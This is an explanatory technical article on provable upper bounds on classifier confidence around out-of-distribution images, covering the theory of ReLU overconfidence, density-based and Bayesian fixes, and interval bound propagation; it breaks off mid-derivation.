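# Certified low-confidence guarantees for ReLU classifiers

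## What a low-confidence guarantee states

A low-confidence guarantee is a mathematical proof that a classifier's highest class probability stays below a stated value for every input in a region. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The region is usually a small box around an image that belongs to none of the classes. Neural networks often give such images a class probability near 1, and researchers turned to proofs because testing any number of samples leaves the rest of the box unchecked. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained the first networks with such guarantees for images that resemble the training data. Earlier guarantees covered only noise and other inputs far from the training data.

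### The classifier and its confidence

The classifiers in question are ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies the ReLU to every coordinate of the result. The last layer skips the ReLU. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a network with $L$ layers,

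$$z_0 = x,\qquad z_i = \max(0,\; W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)\ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,L-1,\qquad f(x) = W_L z_{L-1} + b_L .$$

The output $f(x)$ consists of $K$ numbers, one for each class. These are the logits: raw scores that may be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(f_j(x)-f_k(x)\big)} .$$

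The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. As the right-hand form shows, only the differences between logits matter. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 87% without changing the label.

Because the probabilities sum to one, the largest of the $K$ class probabilities is at least $1/K$, and it equals $1/K$ only when all the logits are equal. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is therefore 10%. With a hundred classes it would be 1%. A confidence of 15% is close to the minimum for ten classes but fifteen times the minimum for a hundred.

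An in-distribution input is the kind the network was trained to label. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes. The softmax must spread 100% over the $K$ classes whatever the image shows, so it can indicate an unfamiliar input only by a flat spread. Using the confidence to detect OOD inputs is an old idea in the field and is still in use. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that small changes lower the confidence more easily on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones. Its method searches near each input for the point of lowest confidence. A low-confidence guarantee instead concerns the highest confidence near an input.

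### The exact statement and its purpose

"Nearby" usually means an l∞ ball: all inputs that differ from a given input $x$ by at most a radius $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. Image pixels here run from 0 to 1, and Bitterwolf and colleagues also keep the ball inside that range, so that everything in it is a valid image:

$$B(x,\varepsilon) = \{\,x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,d\,\}.$$

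The ball is geometrically a box. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a value stored in 256 levels can change by up to two levels in either direction, and all 3,072 values can change at once. Even if we count only the images that an ordinary file can store, the box holds up to $5^{3072}$ of them, a number with more than two thousand digits, so it is impossible to run the network on every one.

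For a threshold $\tau$, the guarantee is

$$p_k(x') \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x,\varepsilon) \text{ and every class } k = 1,\dots,K.$$

Equivalently, the maximum confidence over the ball is at most $\tau$. The condition has to cover every class, because a bound on only the class predicted at $x$ would allow the confidence in another class to exceed $\tau$ elsewhere in the ball. Every network satisfies the guarantee when $\tau = 1$, and none can when $\tau < 1/K$. A network whose logits are always equal satisfies it for any $\tau \geq 1/K$, because its confidence is $1/K$ everywhere, but such a network is useless. The guarantee is therefore worth having only in a classifier that stays confident on the classes it is meant to recognise.

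A low-confidence guarantee is useful because the surrounding system can act on low confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give the examples of a vehicle that turns to its other sensors and a diagnostic system that asks a doctor to check the result. More generally, the system can call in a human or move into a safe state. If it responds this way whenever the confidence is at most $\tau$, the guarantee shows that it does so for every input in the ball.

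*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) explains why the ball is placed around an OOD image. Such an image is by definition far from the classes in meaning, so no imperceptible change should make the classifier accept it. The right answer is less clear around in-distribution images. A photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after a slight alteration that looks like camera noise, but some alterations of the same size are so atypical that one could argue for treating the result as OOD.

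### How it differs from a robustness certificate

Most certificates in the literature on neural networks concern the label. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, express them through margins. If $y$ is the correct class of $x$, the network is certifiably robust at $x$ when

$$\min_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \big( f_y(x') - f_j(x') \big) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } j .$$

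The logit of $y$ then remains the largest throughout the ball, so the predicted label never changes. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) treats this property and the low-confidence property as two specifications for one verification method. The first requires the correct label to keep the highest probability on an ordinary input, while the second requires every label's probability to stay below a chosen ceiling on an OOD input.

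Robustness and the low-confidence guarantee do not imply each other. Suppose a ten-class network gives "dog" a probability of at least 99% at every point of some ball. The label is constant, so a robustness certificate exists in principle, but the low-confidence guarantee is false for every threshold under 99%. Now suppose a second ten-class network gives "dog" 30%, "cat" 28% and the other eight classes a little over 5% each at the centre of its ball, and that the values for "dog" and "cat" are swapped at another point in the ball. If no class exceeds 30% anywhere in the ball, the low-confidence guarantee holds at $\tau = 0.3$, but no robustness certificate can exist because the label changes.

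A proof that the confidence stays above 50% throughout a ball also proves that the label is constant there, because two classes tie for the top wherever the label changes, and neither can then hold more than 50%. A low-confidence guarantee does not rule out label changes within the ball. It doesn't need to around an OOD image, since no label is correct.

The two conditions also differ in shape. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) assumes for simplicity that the set of acceptable outputs has flat sides. The label condition satisfies this assumption because it consists of linear inequalities between pairs of logits. The condition $p_k \le \tau$ involves a sum of exponentials, so with three or more classes its boundary in logit space is curved, and a tool made for label margins needs an extra step to handle it.

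### Attacks and certificates

Let $m$ be the maximum confidence over the ball. Computing $m$ exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it.

An attack searches the ball for an input with high confidence. The usual method starts at a point in the ball, computes which small change to the pixels would raise the confidence, takes a step in that direction, and moves any pixel that has left the ball back to its edge. After a few hundred steps and a few restarts, it returns the highest confidence it has found, $a$. The point that produced $a$ lies in the ball, so $a \le m$.

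An attack can establish only that inequality, and the search fails unusually easily on OOD inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that all the neurons of some layer may receive negative values over a whole region of the ball. The ReLUs then output zeros, so the gradient is exactly zero and gives the search no direction. They therefore ran 500 steps from each of five starting points, and also tested each network on the images that had worked best against the other networks. Without those images, at least one training method looked far more robust on handwritten digits than it was. Meinke and colleagues found a worse case when they attacked the released models of two published defences, ATOM and ACET. The original evaluation had reported near-perfect results for changes of up to 8/255, about 0.03. Under the new attacks, three of the models had almost no robustness to changes of up to 0.01.

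A certificate works from the other side. It replaces the outputs that the ball can really produce with a larger set that is easier to describe, and takes the highest confidence in that larger set. *Relaxation* is the technical name for the replacement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the rule that makes it valid: a relaxation may add activations that no real input produces, but it must never exclude a real one. The resulting number $u$, the certified confidence bound, therefore cannot be smaller than $m$, and

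$$a \;\le\; m \;\le\; u .$$

If $a > \tau$, the guarantee is false, and the attack has found an image that proves it. If $u \le \tau$, the guarantee is true. If $\tau$ lies between them, the question stays open until someone finds a stronger attack or a tighter bound. A certified bound of 100% is not evidence that the network is confident anywhere in the ball, because the relaxation may be too coarse. Attacks and verification can also bound the number of robust inputs in a collection. For label robustness, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that only the inputs on which an attack fails can be robust, while verification gives a lower bound on how many are.

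The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a verification method sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. Neither property alone guarantees that a method is useful, because a program that never certifies anything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Treating a failed attack as a certificate is unsound, for the reasons above. Methods based on relaxation are sound but usually incomplete, so they may fail to certify a ball on which the confidence is low.

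Users of a safety proof cannot give up soundness, and the scoring of the annual competition for verification tools reflects this. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned none for an undecided case, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the organisers checked the alleged counterexample by running the network on it. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, describe it as complete for ReLU networks given enough time, but the time needed for an exact answer can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

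### The chimpanzee

A picture of a chimpanzee shows the difference between low confidence at a point and low confidence on a ball. One of the networks in the example learned by outlier exposure, a training method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced. They add to the usual training loss a second term, which they compute on a large set of unrelated images, the training out-distribution:

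$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)\Big].$$

The first term falls as the probability of the correct class $y$ rises. The second is smallest when all $K$ probabilities equal $1/K$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (0.5 in the image experiments). For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, with every picture that also appears in CIFAR removed. The effect carried over to kinds of image absent from training. Averaged over several test sets, the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a random OOD image rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. But the second term depends on the network's output only at the training images, so it doesn't limit the confidence a short distance away from them.

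Bitterwolf and colleagues compared five CIFAR-10 networks on three images: a dog, a chimpanzee from the related dataset CIFAR-100, and an altered version of the chimpanzee. They made the alteration, which is hardly visible, by attacking the outlier-exposure network inside the ball of radius 0.01. One network had ordinary training and another was trained with outlier exposure. The other three are CCU, which attaches estimates of how common an input is to the softmax; ACET, which trains on the worst points an attack finds around unrelated images; and GOOD80, which is trained to have low certified bounds.

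| Training method | Dog | Chimpanzee | Altered chimpanzee | Proved for the whole ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | nothing |
| Outlier exposure | 98% | 15% | 100% | nothing |
| CCU | 100% | 18% | 99% | nothing useful |
| ACET | 99% | 12% | 13% | nothing |
| GOOD80 | 100% | 12% | 15% | below 22.7% |

Outlier exposure works as intended on the original chimpanzee image, where the network's confidence is 15%, not far above the minimum of 10%. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 raises the same network's confidence to 100%. Every network in the table labels all three images "dog", so comparing the labels of the two chimpanzee images would not reveal this increase.

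ACET has the lowest confidence on the altered image, but the attack that made this image targeted a different network, and no proof limits the confidence that a better attack on ACET might reach. These figures show only that ACET's maximum confidence on the ball is between 13% and 100%. For GOOD80, the maximum is between 15% and 22.7%. The 22.7% bound comes from interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network. It applies only to this ball, so a different photograph of a chimpanzee would need its own computation.

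A system that uses GOOD80 and asks for a human check whenever confidence is 25% or lower would ask for one on every image in the ball and would still accept the dog. If the limit were 20%, the proof would no longer guarantee a check on every image in the ball, though the altered chimpanzee, at 15%, would still get one.

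## Why an ordinary ReLU network cannot be unconfident everywhere

The 22.7% bound for GOOD80 covers one small ball around one photograph. A more ambitious goal would be a classifier with low confidence on every input far from its training data. Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU network cannot achieve this if inputs may be arbitrarily large, because multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

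### Flat pieces

At a given input, each ReLU multiplies its number by 0 or by 1. Write these zeros and ones for layer $i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $S_i$. As long as the pattern of zeros and ones stays the same, the logits are

$$f(x) = Vx + a,\qquad V = W_L S_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots S_1 W_1,$$

where the constant vector $a$ collects the effects of the offsets $b_i$. A function of this form, a matrix times the input plus a constant, is affine. Row $k$ of $V$, written $v_k$, determines how fast the $k$-th logit changes in each direction.

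The inputs that share an activation pattern fill a polytope, a region with flat sides, because each neuron contributes one linear inequality in $x$. A network with $N$ hidden neurons has at most $2^N$ patterns, so a finite number of polytopes covers the whole input space. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a small example with two input coordinates. Three neurons in the first layer divide the plane along three lines into seven regions. One neuron in the second layer adds a boundary that bends wherever it crosses one of those lines. This boundary splits six of the seven regions, making thirteen. Some are bounded, and the others extend to infinity.

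Convolutions, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling preserve this structure, so the argument applies to most standard image classifiers that use ReLUs, not only to the fully connected networks in the formula.

### Along a ray from the origin

For any nonzero input $x$, the points $\alpha x$ trace a ray from the origin as $\alpha$ grows. For an image, moving along this ray means multiplying every pixel value by $\alpha$. Hein and colleagues begin with a lemma showing that the ray stays in a single polytope once $\alpha$ is large enough.

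Polytopes are convex, so each one contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A ray that leaves a polytope can never return, because the part of the ray in between would also have to lie in the polytope. Since there are only finitely many polytopes, the ray changes polytope finitely many times and then stays in the last one forever.

In that last polytope every logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$:

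$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\!\cdot x + a_k .$$

Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$. Its probability is

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k^*} \exp\big(-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_j)\cdot x + a_j - a_{k^*}\big)} .$$

If no other class has the same slope, every exponent tends to minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1.

Only a tie for the largest slope could prevent this. When $v_{k^*}$ and $v_j$ are different vectors, the two slopes are equal only if $x$ lies on the hyperplane $(v_{k^*}-v_j)\cdot x = 0$. There are finitely many such hyperplanes and they have no volume, so the theorem holds for almost every $x$. When the two rows are identical, the slopes are equal throughout the polytope, so the theorem excludes this case by assumption. The full statement is that if $V$ has no two identical rows in any polytope,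 then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with $p_k(\alpha x) \to 1$ as $\alpha \to \infty$.

Suppose a two-class network has the logits $f_1 = 0.8\alpha$ and $f_2 = 0.3\alpha + 1$ in the last polytope that a ray enters. Their difference is $0.5\alpha - 1$, so the confidence in class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-(0.5\alpha-1)})$, which is 73% at $\alpha = 4$, 98.2% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.9998% at $\alpha = 30$. The constant 1 in the second logit only delays the rise, because the first logit grows faster with $\alpha$.

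Some detection methods divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 10, the confidence at $\alpha = 10$ drops from 98.2% to 60%, but it returns to 98.2% by $\alpha = 82$. Hein and colleagues conclude that no such processing of the outputs can detect these inputs. Training an extra class for "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem either. If that class has an ordinary logit, it adds a row to $V$ and eventually has the highest logit only on the rays where its slope is the largest.

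### How far the theorem reaches

Scaling nearly any image by a large enough $\alpha$ takes it out of the valid pixel range. Within this range the logits are bounded, so the confidence has a maximum below 1, and the theorem puts no lower limit on that maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply within this range. GOOD80, a ReLU network, can therefore have a low proven upper bound on its confidence over a ball of valid images.

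They also measured how much an image must be scaled before the effect appears. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a random noise image and searched for the smallest factor $\alpha \ge 1$ that brought the confidence to 99.9% when the image was multiplied by it. Then they moved the scaled images back into the valid range and counted how many still had confidence above 95%. They compared ordinary training with ACET, which used noise as its unrelated images in this experiment, on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and the two CIFAR datasets.

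| Dataset | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% once back in range, ordinary | Above 95% once back in range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The ACET network for MNIST becomes highly confident, as the theorem predicts, but only when inputs are scaled far beyond anything a camera or scanner produces. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary and ACET networks need the same median scaling factor, but almost all the resulting valid images get high confidence from the ordinary network and none do from the ACET network. Confidence outside the pixel range is therefore a poor guide to confidence inside it. The high figures for ordinary training show a real weakness on valid images, but this is an experimental result that does not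 follow from the theorem.

Hein and colleagues thought it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate the assumption about identical rows, unless its output were constant anyway. It does fail where every neuron of some layer outputs zero throughout a polytope, because $V$ is then zero, all its rows are equal, and the confidence stays constant. If the first layer has $m$ neurons with mutually orthogonal weight vectors, moving far enough in a random direction switches them all off with probability $1/2^m$. For 200 neurons that is less than one in $10^{60}$, so these exceptions hardly matter in practice.

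A designer can also choose weights that break the assumption. Two layers of ReLUs can compute the function $\max(0,\, 1-\sum_i |x_i - c_i|)$, since $|t| = \max(0,t)+\max(0,-t)$. This function is a bump that has height 1 at the point $c$ and is zero outside a bounded region. Suppose a two-class network's logits are 10 times two such bumps, with centres far enough apart that the bumps do not overlap. Its confidence is 99.995% at either centre and exactly 50% everywhere far away. The theorem therefore applies to the weights that ordinary training produces, not to everything a ReLU network could compute. In 2018 Hein and colleagues considered it completely open how training could enforce such behaviour.

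The proof also works for other activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. It does not cover curved ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that people often overstate the scope of results about ReLU networks far from the data. They measured a network that used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and found that its outputs grew in both directions. A single GELU is almost linear for large positive numbers and almost zero for large negative ones, which suggests that the outputs should grow in one direction and flatten out in the other.

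### Networks made of bumps

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design that places a smooth bump at each of the $n$ training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x-x_l\|^2} .$$

Far from all the training points every bump is nearly zero. So are all the logits, and the softmax is then nearly uniform. The theorem for these networks also gives a distance. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point, and let $M$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |w_{jl}-w_{kl}|$ over pairs of classes. If

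$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{M}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)},$$

every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$. For ten classes with $\gamma = 1$, $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep the confidence at or below 11%. Doubling $M$ raises the distance only to 2.77. The 2018 paper called a comparable result for neural networks a very important open problem.

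### Certified Certain Uncertainty

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, supplied such a result for a modified ReLU classifier. Their model is Certified Certain Uncertainty, the CCU of the chimpanzee table. It keeps the ReLU network but combines its softmax output, here written $s_y(x)$, with two density models. The density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ estimates how common an input like $x$ is in the in-distribution, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ does the same for a training out-distribution. The final probability of class $y$ is

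$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{s_y(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)} .$$

This is the rule of conditional probability for an input that is either in-distribution or OOD, where all labels are equally likely if it is OOD. The constant $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1.

The formula is a weighted average of the softmax and the uniform distribution. Suppose there are ten classes and the softmax gives one of them 100%. If the density at $x$ is a hundred times as high under $p_{\text{in}}$ as under $p_{\text{out}}$, the confidence is 99.1%. If the densities are equal, it is 55%, and if $p_{\text{out}}$ is a hundred times as high, it is 10.9%. The averaging never changes the order of the classes, so it does not itself reduce accuracy.

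Everything now depends on the densities far from the data. Meinke and Hein avoided the more powerful generative models because nobody could control their densities there. They chose mixtures of Gaussians, with a hundred components in each:

$$p_{\text{in}}(x)=\sum_k A_k \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{d(x,\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\Big),\qquad p_{\text{out}}(x)=\sum_l B_l \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{d(x,\nu_l)^2}{2\theta_l^2}\Big).$$

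Here $d$ is a distance that accounts for how the training images vary, because plain pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. The theorem requires every out-distribution width $\theta_l$ to exceed every in-distribution width $\sigma_k$. A wide Gaussian has thicker tails than a narrow one, so under this condition $p_{\text{out}}$ dominates far away and the average becomes uniform. If the in-distribution Gaussians were wider, the formula would return the raw softmax far away, where its confidence tends to 1. Meinke and Hein maintained the condition by raising any $\theta_l$ below twice the largest $\sigma_k$ to that value at every training step.

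Their distance theorem concerns an input $z$ whose nearest training point is $x_i$. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ belong to the in-distribution Gaussian with the smallest $d(z,\mu_k)/\sigma_k$, let $\nu$, $\theta$ and $B$ belong to an out-distribution Gaussian, and let $\Delta = \theta^2/\sigma^2 - 1$. If

$$d(z,x_i) \;\ge\; d(x_i,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\Big(\frac{2}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\Delta}\Big) + \theta\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta}\log\frac{(K-1)\sum_k A_k}{\varepsilon\lambda B}}\,,$$

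no class has a probability above $(1+\varepsilon)/K$ at $z$. (The printed theorem lacks the 2 under the root, but the steps of the proof produce it.) The first two terms allow for the distances between the training point and the two centres. The last is the distance the wider Gaussian needs to win.

The simplest case uses one Gaussian each for the in- and out-distributions, with a shared centre and $\theta = 2\sigma$, so $\Delta = 3$. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio $A/B$ is then $2^{3072}$, and its logarithm is far larger than the other terms under the square root. For ten classes, the confidence is at most 11% at every point more than 75.4σ from the centre. Lowering the bound to 10.01% increases this distance only to 75.5σ. A typical sample from the in-distribution Gaussian lies about 55σ from the centre. If the softmax confidence is 100%, CCU's final confidence falls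 from 99% to 11% within a shell less than 0.2σ thick, and the two densities determine where that shell lies.

A switch that depends on such simple densities will sometimes be in the wrong place. On CIFAR-10, CCU had a test error of 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network, but it gave 529 of the 10,000 test images a confidence below 11%. High confidence on inputs unlike the training data matters more for safety. CCU made this mistake on the altered chimpanzee because, by the theorem's measure, a photograph of an animal is not far from the training data. The same density ratio also bounds the confidence over a ball around an input.

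### Repairs that change how the logits grow

Other researchers have looked for fixes that don't need a density model of the images. Most of these fixes guarantee low confidence only in the limit as $\alpha \to \infty$, without giving a distance beyond which the guarantee holds.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the single set of trained weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights and average the predictions. In the two-class case, the averaging roughly replaces the logit difference $D$ with

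$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v}},$$

where $v$ is the variance of $D$ under the random weights. Along a ray, $D$ and $\sqrt v$ both end up growing in proportion to $\alpha$, so the quotient settles at a constant and the confidence stays below 1. A Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone is enough. How far below 1 the confidence stays depends on the spread of the weights. In the two-class example above, where $D = 0.5\alpha - 1$, a standard deviation of $0.5\alpha$ gives a limit of 83%, but one of $0.1\alpha$ gives 99.97%. Widening the Gaussian lowers the limit, and it also lowers the confidence on the training data.

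*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) attributes the remaining overconfidence to the variance, which grows only with the square of the distance. The paper adds a random function with mean zero to each logit. This function has almost no variance near the data, but farther out its variance grows with the cube of the distance. The quotient then shrinks like $1/\sqrt\alpha$, and the confidence tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes. The decline is slow, because the distance must quadruple to halve the quotient. The proof also approximates both the network and the softmax average, so it is weaker than a certificate for the classifier as it runs. In experiments, the confidence leveled off at modest values of $\alpha$.

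Another option is to keep the logits bounded. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed mean and variance. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits then stay bounded, so the confidence cannot tend to 1. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks that learn to predict a number. They proved that one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite bound at every distance. The result depends on how training proceeds, because no single bound covers all the normalised networks that fit the data equally well. Bounding the logits is also a much weaker guarantee than low confidence, because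 with two classes a logit difference of 10 already gives 99.995% confidence.

A model can also measure density on the features inside the network instead of on the image. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting the responses of single cells, restates a theorem of this kind for a model called NatPN, which uses the density as its evidence for a prediction. By the same lemma about rays, the features eventually move off to infinity in a straight line along almost every ray, and the density there tends to zero. The theorem again gives only a limit, not a distance at which the density becomes low.

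Rashid and colleagues themselves use an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, in a method called PreLoad. Its logit is a sum of squares of the last hidden layer's features $g_j(x)$ with positive weights:

$$f_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(x)^2 + b,\qquad w_j > 0 .$$

The ordinary logits grow at most linearly along a ray, while the extra class's logit grows quadratically, so the extra class's probability tends to 1 along almost every ray. The confidence in each of the $K$ real classes then tends to 0 instead of $1/K$. The extra logit can still remain smaller than an ordinary one for a long distance along the ray. If an ordinary logit is $0.5\alpha$ and the extra one is $0.001\alpha^2$, the extra one is larger only beyond $\alpha = 500$.

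Rashid and colleagues multiplied random images by 10,000 or moved them a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of in-distribution images. Ordinary networks then accepted more than 99% of the far-away inputs on all five datasets, and networks trained with outlier exposure accepted between 57% and 100%. PreLoad accepted none, and nor did DDU, an earlier method that fits Gaussians to the features of an ordinary network.

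The ranking was different on valid images. DDU accepted an average of 38% of the images across six OOD test sets for CIFAR-10, and PreLoad accepted 6.0%. A classifier with an extra class that used an unsquared logit accepted 5.7%, although it has no guarantee far from the data and failed on some far-away inputs. PreLoad's low rate on valid images therefore seems to come from training the extra class on unrelated images rather than from the squared features that the theorem needs.

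## Interval bounds, from the input box to the confidence

PreLoad, CCU and the Bayesian repairs limit confidence far from the training data, but a guarantee for a small ball around a photograph has to come from the network's weights. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the source of the 22.7% bound for GOOD80, is the simplest way to compute one. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still describes IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods. IBP is fast but loose because it keeps only two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper bound.

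### One layer at a time

Suppose a neuron computes $2a - 3b + 1$ and then applies the ReLU, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 0.5 and 1. The sum is largest at $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, where it equals 1.5, and smallest at $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, where it equals −2. After the ReLU, the neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.5. In general, the upper bound on the sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight, and the lower bound on the sum uses the reverse.

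To do this for a whole layer, split its weight matrix into a positive part $W^+ = \max(W,0)$ and a negative part $W^- = \min(W,0)$, entry by entry. With a bar below for lower bounds and a bar above for upper bounds, the recursion that Meinke and colleagues use is

$$\overline z_i = \max\big(0,\; W_i^+\,\overline z_{i-1} + W_i^-\,\underline z_{i-1} + b_i\big),\qquad \underline z_i = \max\big(0,\; W_i^+\,\underline z_{i-1} + W_i^-\,\overline z_{i-1} + b_i\big).$$

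The lower-bound formula of Bitterwolf and colleagues has upper bounds in both terms, which is a misprint. The recursion starts from the ball, with $\underline z_0 = \max(x-\varepsilon,0)$ and $\overline z_0 = \min(x+\varepsilon,1)$ for images. Starting from $x \pm \varepsilon$ without clipping to $[0,1]$ is also valid but gives slightly looser bounds for pixels that are nearly black or white. The last layer has no ReLU, so its step omits the outer maximum.

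Soundness means that for every $x'$ in the ball, each coordinate of $z_i$ lies between its two bounds. The proof is by induction over the layers. For $i = 0$, the claim is true by the choice of the starting interval. Suppose it holds for layer $i-1$, and let $z$ be a coordinate of that layer, with bounds $\underline z \le z \le \overline z$, and $w$ a weight that multiplies it. If $w \ge 0$, then $w\underline z \le wz \le w\overline z$. If $w < 0$, multiplication reverses the inequalities, so $w\overline z \le wz \le w\underline z$. Adding these inequalities over all coordinates, and then adding the offset, gives the expressions inside the two maxima. The ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the inequalities still hold after it is applied, which proves the claim for layer $i$.

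The proof uses only the fact that the ReLU is increasing, so it also covers the leaky ReLU and the sigmoid. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove the same result for networks built from elementary operations such as copying, adding and multiplying by a constant. These include convolutional and residual networks.

As written, the recursion needs four matrix products per layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, reduce this to two by describing each interval by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$, half its width. An affine layer turns them into

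$$c' = Wc + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. An ordinary forward pass needs one product per layer, so IBP costs about as much as two forward passes. On a small network for handwritten digits, one round of training took Gowal and colleagues 1.5 seconds without IBP and 3.5 seconds with it.

The induction assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up is enough to enclose the network's exact output. But the network in use also rounds, and its output depends on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. If any order is allowed, some order and input give an output outside the computed interval. The gap between a certified bound of 22.7% and a threshold of 25% is normally far larger than such errors, but a bound that meets the threshold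 only in the last decimal place may not hold for the network in use.

### Bounding the difference between two logits

The confidence depends only on differences between logits, so it can be bounded using an upper bound $D_{kj}$ on $f_k - f_j$ over the ball. Running IBP through the last layer and subtracting the lower bound on $f_j$ from the upper bound on $f_k$ gives a sound but loose $D_{kj}$. If both logits depend on the same hidden neuron, the subtraction may use the neuron's highest value for $f_k$ and its lowest for $f_j$, although the neuron has only one value at any input.

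It is better to stop one layer earlier. Let $w_k$ be row $k$ of the last weight matrix and $b_k$ its offset. The difference

$$f_k - f_j = (w_k - w_j)\cdot z_{L-1} + b_k - b_j$$

is itself an affine function of the last hidden layer, so an IBP step applies to it directly:

$$D_{kj} = (w_k-w_j)^+\cdot\overline z_{L-1} + (w_k-w_j)^-\cdot\underline z_{L-1} + b_k - b_j .$$

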